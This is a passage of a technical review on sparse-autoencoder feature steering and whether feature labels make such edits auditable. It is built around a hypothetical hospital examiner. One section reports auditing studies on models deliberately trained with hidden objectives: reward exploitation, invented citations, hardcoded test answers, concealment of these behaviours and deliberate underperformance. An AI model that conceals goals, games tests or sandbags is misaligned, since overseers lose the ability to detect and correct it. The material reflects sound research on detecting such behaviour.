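The famous player is the bigger problem for a deployer, because a fixed edit also applies to questions the model would have answered correctly. The test could not measure how many correct answers the edit would lose, because abstaining was the right response to all 100 questions. Ferrando and colleagues didn't need to count these losses because they were studying a mechanism, but a deployer would need to count them before using the edit.

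Dense steering has the same weakness. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports that adding a dense familiarity direction to one layer of Gemma-4-12B could lower abstention on unknown entities from 73% to zero. Subtracting it raised abstention on well-known entities from 24% to 100%.

The original figure of nearly 100% is also somewhat inflated. Che and Li repeated the experiment on 400 questions, using the lowest of the original steering strengths. They scored the same replies in two ways. The abstention rate under steering was 92% by the original method, which searches replies for stock phrases, but 79% by a language-model judge that they had checked against human raters. The judge's figure without steering was 33%. A rise of 46 points is still large, but phrase matching exaggerated it, as it may have done in the triage experiment.

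### Why a strength of twice the norm matters

The original edits were about twice as long as the activation. An edit of that size at right angles to the activation makes it √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long and turns it by 63°. The next layer rescales its input to a standard length, which shrinks the original content to about 45% of its former size, and later layers receive more of the edit than of the question.

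Che and Li calculated how far this steering moves the feature from its usual values. Adding αd to an activation changes the encoder's reading of the feature by α(w · d), where w is the feature's encoder direction. For the unknown-entity feature, w · d is about 0.28, so a strength of 400 adds 113 to a reading that is typically 4.8, bringing it to about 118. The highest reading they saw without steering was 31.7.

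They then set the feature to chosen values on 400 new questions about unknown entities, editing only the last token of the name.

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, higher than about 95% of natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value reached by the original steering | 49.0% |

A high but natural value made almost no difference (the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points). The extreme value added 12 points, compared with 46 for the full edit, which also steered the tokens after the name. Most of the published effect therefore seems to depend on steering tokens where the feature was not selected to detect anything.

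In another test, they paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from each unknown question into its known partner reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero. Setting a separate dense refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so the method can detect an effect when there is one.

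The small removal effects are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing information at one token and one layer may achieve little if other layers carry the same information. Ferrando and colleagues did see a large drop when they blocked the direction throughout the model. The failure of natural values to cause abstention is stronger evidence, and it shows that this feature, at this location, is not enough to produce the model's ordinary abstention.

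This matters to an examiner because a feature's label is based on texts that cover only its natural values, here up to about 32, while the steering used a value of 118. No examples therefore support the label "unknown entity" at the strength that changes behaviour.

### The default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features stand in for part of the model's computation as well as describing its activations. They could then trace which of its 30 million features switched others on or off for a given question.

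When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features directly caused this response. Features active on any chat prompt switch this group on, so the model declines to answer by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

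Lindsey and colleagues checked this account by changing the features. Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't have the answer. Turning the known-entity features down far enough made the model abstain.

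So a feature for unfamiliar names can miss a false statement about a familiar person. Similarly, Brzezinka found that Qwen3-14B's activations separated real Polish names from invented ones, but only 16% of the model's answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of the real names.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that could close this gap. They excluded abstentions and compared activations from just before right and wrong answers. The best feature in an older Gemma model separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful for flagging doubtful answers but would miss many errors. This feature also responds to sentences about undisclosed information, such as one saying that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

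The Claude results have caveats that match the later findings on Gemma. Turning up the "unknown names" features did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, and steering had interesting effects only at strengths well above the features' usual values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their cases from successful attempts, and say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

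### A model with the opposite default

An account that fits Claude or Gemma may not fit another model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147, all about events after its training data ended. Otherwise it answered whether or not it had the information, so answering appears to be its default. Kazei searched 32,768 SAE features and found none that marked wrong answers in general, as the strongest candidates tracked topics and phrasing.

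One feature did control the model's first word. Adding its direction with a strength of about half the activation's length changed the predicted first word to a typical refusal opening, usually "As" (from "As of my knowledge cutoff"), on 30 out of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. But only about a third of the replies ended as abstentions, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced abstentions at about the same rate, so "starts a sentence with *As*" would be a more accurate label for this feature than "refusal".

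Kazei also steered the model towards abstention on 30 questions it had answered correctly, using a dense direction that detects upcoming refusals. At a strength of 0.9 times the activation's length, only 57% of the replies were still correct and 30% were wrong, so the steering had created new hallucinations.

### A replication that looked like a success

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) looked for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single SAE feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations, scored 0.887, and a difference of means scored 0.859. Vicentino treats the feature and the two dense detectors as statistically indistinguishable because the feature's 95% interval (0.731 to 0.898) overlaps with the probe's.

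The feature was a reasonable detector, but steering with it did not change when the model abstained. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, 0.3% of the dictionary, and compared the result with removing 200 random features to check that the choice of features mattered. The effect of the chosen features was 4 to 8 standard deviations from the random results, which many researchers would report as a success.

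Claude then graded the answers for correctness. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to 0%. Replies that were neither fell from 30% to 23%. Removing the features had apparently made the model more likely to answer but no more accurate. By the before-and-after measures that Huang recommends, the edit corrected none of the answers that had been wrong, and none of those that had been right stayed right.

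A score based only on abstentions could have hidden this. A well-calibrated model should answer questions about known entities, so fewer abstentions there look like progress even if the answers are false. The random control couldn't reveal the problem either, because it showed that these 200 features had an unusual effect but not that the effect was to produce more falsehoods.

But the baseline is strangely low, with the model answering only 8% of questions correctly about entities it supposedly knows. Either the questions are very hard or the grader is very strict, and the fall to zero may involve only a few answers. The 15-point rise in wrong answers is a stronger reason to reject the edit.

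### Detecting ignorance and controlling it

A feature detects ignorance if its value is reliably higher when the model lacks the information. It controls hallucination if changing its value removes wrong answers and leaves right ones alone. The encoder determines what a feature detects, but its effect on the model's answers depends on its decoder direction and on how all the later layers respond to that direction. The SAE's training loss has no term for behaviour in those layers, so a good detector may be a poor control.

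*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of detection without control in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A linear probe separated questions about real and invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, yet multiplying its value by up to 50 changed no refusals and reduced the number of correct answers by two. That feature is at layer 22 of 26, so there may be too few layers after it for the change to take effect. But dense directions can also fail as controls, even when they detect perfectly. Adding the mean-difference vector did worse than scaling the feature, because it made the model abstain less and invent more.

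They had more success after turning a detecting direction 15° towards one that promotes words typical of refusals. Abstention rose from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on subtler fabrications, and the model wrongly abstained on one of 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the rotation caused the improvement, because in a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, every angle from 0° to 90° gave between 80% and 90% abstention.

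The gap also appears in multiple-choice tests that don't involve abstention. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found SAE features in two Gemma 3 models that predicted wrong answers across eight datasets. They screened out features that mainly tracked the prompt format or the order of the options. Changing the remaining features one at a time shifted the models' preferences more than changing random ones, but it rarely corrected an answer. The direction of the shift was also unstable when they reordered the options or reworded the prompt.

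*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes some features that become active only on or after the unsupported words. These features can help flag a sentence for review, but they activate too late to prevent the unsupported words. Other features in the study became active earlier, and changing those affected the output.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report more encouraging results in *Where Confabulation Lives*. They used sparse projections to find directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities, and could change the model's behaviour with little disruption. The same direction can therefore serve for both detection and control, but a deployer has to test each separately, and test control on both known and unknown entities at the steering strength the deployed system will use.

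A feature that only detects ignorance can still be useful without steering. A system can read its value before the model answers, then abstain or look the answer up when the value is high. The feature stays within its natural range, where examples support its label. Brzezinka tested a dense familiarity probe for this purpose and found it competitive with other methods that decide before the model answers, although methods that examine the finished answer predicted errors better on average. An SAE has no clear accuracy advantage for this use. On Qwen3.6-27B, a linear probe detected unknown entities at least as well as the best SAE feature, and Vicentino concludes that the SAE's contribution was interpretability.

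## What auditability requires, and whether feature labels provide it

Suppose a hospital steers its model with a sparse autoencoder feature labeled "uncertainty about facts" (feature 4,112). The hospital clamps this feature to a high value at layer 12 whenever a clinician asks a question, because the model invented fewer drug doses in trials with the feature clamped. An examiner deciding whether to approve this can make five checks.

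| Check | What the examiner would do | How the feature could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which component the hospital changed | Repeat the edit from the hospital's records | The records leave out the SAE's version or the edited tokens |
| Whether the label fits the texts that activate the feature | Read activating texts, and write new ones that express doubt | The feature responds to the word "may", including the month |
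| Whether the label predicts what the edit does | Raise the feature on questions with known answers | The model adds "perhaps" and gives the same wrong dose |
| Whether anything relevant lies outside the dictionary | Look for signs of doubt in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild | Much of the model's information about its own doubt is there |
| Whether another team's SAE has the same feature | Train more SAEs on the same model and look for a matching direction | The other SAEs divide doubt up differently |

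Identifying the edit is easy. If the hospital records the SAE, layer, tokens, feature number and clamped value, anyone with the model can reproduce the steered activation exactly. The same is true of a dense vector that the hospital keeps on file, so any advantage of sparse steering has to come from the other four checks.

### How language models write and score labels

An SAE has too many features for people to label them all, so a language model writes most labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They take up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a short description. They then draw 100 test texts, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini uses the description to predict which ones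 activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

A feature's label can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label, such as "the clinic closes in May" for a feature labeled "uncertainty about facts". A false negative is a text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, such as "nobody has established a safe dose" for the same feature.

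Neither error lowers the score much. If a fifth of the activating texts don't fit the label, the guessing model will get about 10 of the 50 wrong, and the label can still score 0.9. False negatives have even less effect, because random texts rarely mention the concept. If one text in a thousand expresses doubt about a fact and the feature misses half of these, only about one test in 40 will include a miss.

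### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for such errors in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". They turned this feature down strongly and had the model complete a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote "coffin" and the steered model wrote "casket", so the feature seems to represent a string of letters rather than a drink.

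They found other labels with the same problem. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also responds to "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", responds to exposure in photography, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings. A feature that supposedly marks discussions of climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

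Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee-related labels, and the team wrote a list of ten terms to suit each one. The matching feature was the most active of the five on only two of the lists. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee", but they respond to different words and have different effects when used for steering.

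Other labels matched their features' behaviour well. One of the coffee features in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. A feature for regret and sadness made the model continue cheerful prompts with melancholy stories.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are worrying in a method meant for safety-critical use. That is a good reason not to trust an untested label, but a weaker objection to the hospital's plan. An examiner with only one feature to check can spend days on it, and would probably find a mistake like "coffin" by trying words that share letters with the obvious ones.

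### Features that miss texts they should respond to

False negatives are harder to find because a list of activating texts never includes them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured them without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

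They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't explain these misses, because human raters judged 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

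The 6% figure is probably too low for a feature like "uncertainty about facts". Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often stopped responding when the examples were cut to about 21 tokens. These exclusions removed 79% of their original sample and favoured simple features. Whether a sentence expresses doubt often depends on what came several sentences earlier.

One known cause of false negatives is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not activate on a text about algebra if the dictionary also has an "algebra" feature. Larger dictionaries have more specific features, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. In the hospital's SAE, a separate feature for doubtful doses might activate instead of feature 4,112 in the texts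 that matter most. The clamp would still work, since it sets the feature's value regardless of the text. But an examiner who reads the feature's natural values to learn when the model is uncertain would miss those cases.

### Whether a label predicts the effect of steering

The entity features showed that a feature can detect something well but control it poorly, so a label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature without describing the effect of steering with it. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature for mentions of tennis and asked the model to complete "My favorite sport is". At a strength of 1, the answer changed from baseball to soccer. The model began to discuss tennis only at a strength of 2.

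Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this relationship in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed an average label score and an average steering score on AxBench. They then checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the one with better labels also steered better.

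Kendall's τ for these comparisons, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Leaving ties aside, the SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and disappeared in those with hundreds of active features per token.

Many features hardly affect the output, so the team repeated the analysis after selecting features that do. They turned up each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Keeping only the features with the largest changes more than doubled the average steering score (maximum 2) on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. The correlation between an SAE's label score and its improvement in steering score was −0.069, indistinguishable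 from zero.

Wang and colleagues' measurement doesn't quite support their conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best. They correlated label scores with the percentage improvement in steering after feature selection, and an SAE that starts with a higher steering score has to gain more to improve by the same percentage. SAEs with better labels tended to start higher, so they could still steer better after selection even though their percentage improvement was no larger.

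The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-labelled feature steers more predictably than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. For a single feature like the hospital's, the study is mainly a reason to test the feature's effect directly. That test has to cover whole answers, since the feature Kazei found in Qwen3-1.7B would pass a test of only the opening words.

### What the dictionary leaves out

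Clamping adds back the reconstruction error, so part of every activation passes through the edit unlabeled. If the information about the model's uncertainty is in that part, an examiner can read every feature in the dictionary and still miss it.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. Another predicted 15% to 72% of the error vector itself, depending on the SAE. They suspect that the predictable part includes features the SAE hasn't learned yet, which a larger dictionary might add.

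Larger SAEs may not reduce the unpredictable part of the error. In the middle layers, that part stayed about the same size when SAEs got wider but the number of active features was fixed. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same texts as small ones. Leaving out either part of the error made the model's next-word predictions worse, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

It is therefore useful for an examiner to measure the reconstruction error on the hospital's own clinical notes, where it may be much larger than the error SAE developers usually report, which is measured on web text. Another useful test is to train a linear probe to detect doubt from the whole activation and compare it with the best features. If the probe does much better, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team found for harmful prompts, that suggests the dictionary is missing something. In Vicentino's audit of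 Qwen3.6-27B, the difference was within the margin of error.

### How many true features an SAE finds

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four SAE designs on this data and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

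In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, which would usually count as a good reconstruction, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values for each activation, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A feature for doubt about medical facts may well be rare in an SAE's training text, and these designs tended to miss rare features.

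When the team made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. The test may be harder than the real problem, because random directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. Their typical cosine is about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran a similar test with 768 dimensions and got a different ranking. Existing designs did well when the dictionary was small and the features were about equally common, and worse as either condition changed. TopK, which did best in the previous test, was among the designs that failed in this one. Even with equally common features, the average cosine between its directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. Nobody knows which of these artificial tests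 is closer to a real model.

Choi and colleagues blame much of the problem on the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature values in a single step. In their easiest setting, a standard SAE had almost perfect directions, but its feature values correlated at only 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for the best values separately for each activation raised the correlation to 0.975 without changing the dictionary. Some false negatives may therefore come from a poor encoder rather than a wrong feature. Their method, ConSDL, solves for the values this way throughout training and recovered nearly all the true features in all 16 of their artificial settings.

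### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual quality scores distinguish good SAEs from bad ones on a real model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one component held at or near random values. They fixed the decoder directions at random in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

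| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with a random component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the last measure tests whether copying feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" makes the model output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language.

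These results look devastating for SAEs, but the comparison is kinder to the random versions than it seems. The detection score in the right-hand column comes from the version with fixed decoder directions, which scored only about 0.55 on editing. The editing score comes from the version whose directions could move, and those directions weren't very random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

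d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, so the result can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. When the team raised the required cosine to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31u, editing fell to 0.68 and detection to 0.64. Since chance is 0.5 for detection, that is a loss of more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Across several models and layers, full training gave a statistically significant improvement in about two thirds of the comparisons on these two measures.

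Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method. The most important lesson for an examiner is that the label score depends only on when a feature is active. A feature can therefore have an excellent label even if its decoder direction, which steering uses, is largely random. The label on feature 4,112 might have scored 0.9 whether or not its decoder direction was largely random. The score is still informative, since only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 when the encoder was the random part, but it doesn't test the decoder direction, which the hospital also relies on.

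### Whether another SAE would find the same feature

The features an SAE learns depend on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this random start. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features, and two smaller ones for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

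A feature with a good label may not reappear in a second SAE. One Pythia feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 and responded to letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up a model's activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

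In a later and more encouraging study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, much higher than in the earlier study, though the model was small and they compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

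Labels for unstable features also mentioned substrings more often, nearly 39% of the time compared with 11% for stable features, whose labels more often described phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy by reading the labels alone. On this evidence, a feature labelled "uncertainty about facts" seems more likely to be stable than one labelled "the letters *coff*". But the coffee feature's actual label was "references to coffee", so this test depends on the label being accurate.

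When a feature does not reappear in another run, the information behind it may still be there. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, but each run divides the region differently. Suppose one SAE represents three kinds of doubt with three directions at right angles, and another has a feature lying equally between them. That feature has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it counts as missing, although the three together can reproduce it exactly. An examiner who found this would know that the hospital's edit acts on something real, but that the feature's name reflects one of several possible ways to describe it.

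Developers can make SAEs more consistent across runs. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize this, reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs with suitable design choices. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs mainly from features that had reappeared across runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction. ConSDL improved the consistency of feature directions by 17.6% over the average of six SAE designs. In artificial tests by Choi and colleagues, methods that gave more consistent results also recovered more of the true features. Consistency is therefore evidence that a feature is real, but not proof, because the same error can appear in two runs.

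The hospital's examiner can apply this to one feature with moderate effort. If feature 4,112 reappears in nine out of ten new SAEs trained from different random seeds, its existence doesn't depend much on chance. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the SAEs in the public Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

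### Whether inspection helps auditors

Features that fail some of these checks can still be useful if they help auditors find problems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective when questioned. They then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model, and three found it. The exercise shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much SAEs or any other tool contributed. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because a team that already knows the objective can't search for it again.

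In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

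| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Automated batches in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated batches of replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Dense steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. The SAE tool showed the agent the labels of the most active features on 50 general questions, after another model had filtered out incoherent sets. This tool helped little on any type of model. Some other tools that use activations did better, including a dense steering vector designed to draw out confessions.

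SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With SAE labels it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the automated prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, and a tool that translates activations into plain-language descriptions succeeded in 14.

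In another case the labels were accurate but the agent didn't use them. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed it up. The public SAE was made for the original Llama model, before Sheshadri and colleagues added the hidden behaviours, so it may have lacked features for them.

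SAE labels have so far added little to what simpler tools can find, but these results don't show that prompting is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 exercise in which auditors without access to model internals failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. On the hardest models in AuditBench, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

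Even a strong result here would support the hospital's plan only indirectly, because finding a problem is different from certifying an intervention. An investigator needs one good lead and loses only time by following a misleading label, so a tool that helps in half of all cases is well worth having. An examiner who certifies feature 4,112 has to be confident that raising it does nothing harmful across all the questions clinicians will ask, and a misleading label could lead them to approve a dangerous edit. In the regulation case, the agent confirmed its suspicion by questioning the model. The hospital's examiner would likewise have to run the steered model on cases with known answers, however convincing the label was.

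## Whether side effects can be foreseen

The third premise in the case for sparse steering is that an examiner who knows what a feature represents can foresee the side effects of clamping it. Even if the label on feature 4,112 is accurate and clamping the feature makes the model invent fewer drug doses, the hospital's examiner still needs to know what else the clamp changes. For example, the model might also become worse at arithmetic or more reluctant to suggest a diagnosis.

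That premise can mean several things:

- Sparse steering has fewer side effects than dense steering, so there is less to foresee.
- An examiner can predict the side effects from the feature's label.
- An examiner can predict them from measurements taken before anyone steers the model.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a method with few side effects may still have surprising ones, and measurements may predict a feature's side effects well even when its label is useless.

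### Predicting side effects from labels

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of labels. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features whose labels concerned social bias or politics, using each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They ran two tests of bias and two of general ability, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features, and fell sharply outside that range.

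Within the usable range, the labels predicted some of the effects. Raising the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Someone reading that label would probably expect gender bias to fall, and might not think to check age bias.

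Some of these effects are easy to explain afterwards. Views on abortion and immigration often go together in political writing, so a model may well link them. An examiner who knew this might have predicted the effect on immigration answers, but probably not that it would be larger than the immigration feature's own effect. The scores are noisy because the team estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. The "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" features did roughly what their labels suggest, tending to reduce all nine kinds of bias in one of the tests.

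In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found much more serious side effects when they steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more unsafe requests. They recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped the candidates one at a time, and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently. The table shows the results of clamping that feature to two values. The refusal rates were measured on Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

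| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

An examiner could have guessed from the label "refusal" that the model would refuse more safe requests, but the drop in its knowledge and arithmetic scores was harder to foresee. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. On MMLU, for example, the model became much more likely to choose option C whatever the question. Using a refusal feature to reduce hallucination is therefore risky, because the same edit can make a model decline some questions it could have answered and give false answers to others.

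To test whether the damage was specific to the refusal feature, the team also turned up a feature for Western philosophy. Accuracy sometimes fell even further than with the refusal feature, and the model's output included the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from pushing hard on any feature, so an examiner can't foresee it from the feature's label. The team added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the damage. They used a fairly small SAE at one early layer, and steering with a better one might do less harm. But clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also reduced accuracy on MMLU, from 68.0% to 59.1%, and on TruthfulQA, from 68.7% to 64.6%.

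More recent software has the same problem. In *MIND THE PERFORMANCE GAP*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. The team requested 14 behaviours, such as "funny" or "concise and direct", while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, and compared the results with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. A language model rated each reply out of 5 for how well it showed the behaviour and out of 5 for coherence.

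| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the behaviour, in ways its description would not suggest. On the smaller model, steering towards "concise and direct" left accuracy at 61%, but steering towards "educational and accessible" reduced it to 25%. Part of the loss may come from replies that never reached a clear answer, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong. They tested only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might reduce accuracy less.

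Labels therefore help an examiner predict effects on the named topic, and sometimes on nearby topics. They did not indicate the general loss of accuracy, which is probably the side effect a hospital should fear most. None of these three studies tested a dense vector on the same tasks, so they can't show whether dense steering would have done less damage.

### Side effects of dense steering

The broadest evidence on dense steering comes from *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which tested five methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three of the methods use mean differences, and two use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The team steered each model towards one goal at a time and measured the effects on 17 datasets covering hallucination, reasoning, bias, flattery, moral judgement and political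 views.

Steering reduced hallucination unevenly. On factual questions based on Wikipedia, it hardly helped Gemma or Qwen, but two of the methods improved Llama's score by half. Steering was somewhat better at reducing answers that contradict a supplied text, though the best method varied from model to model.

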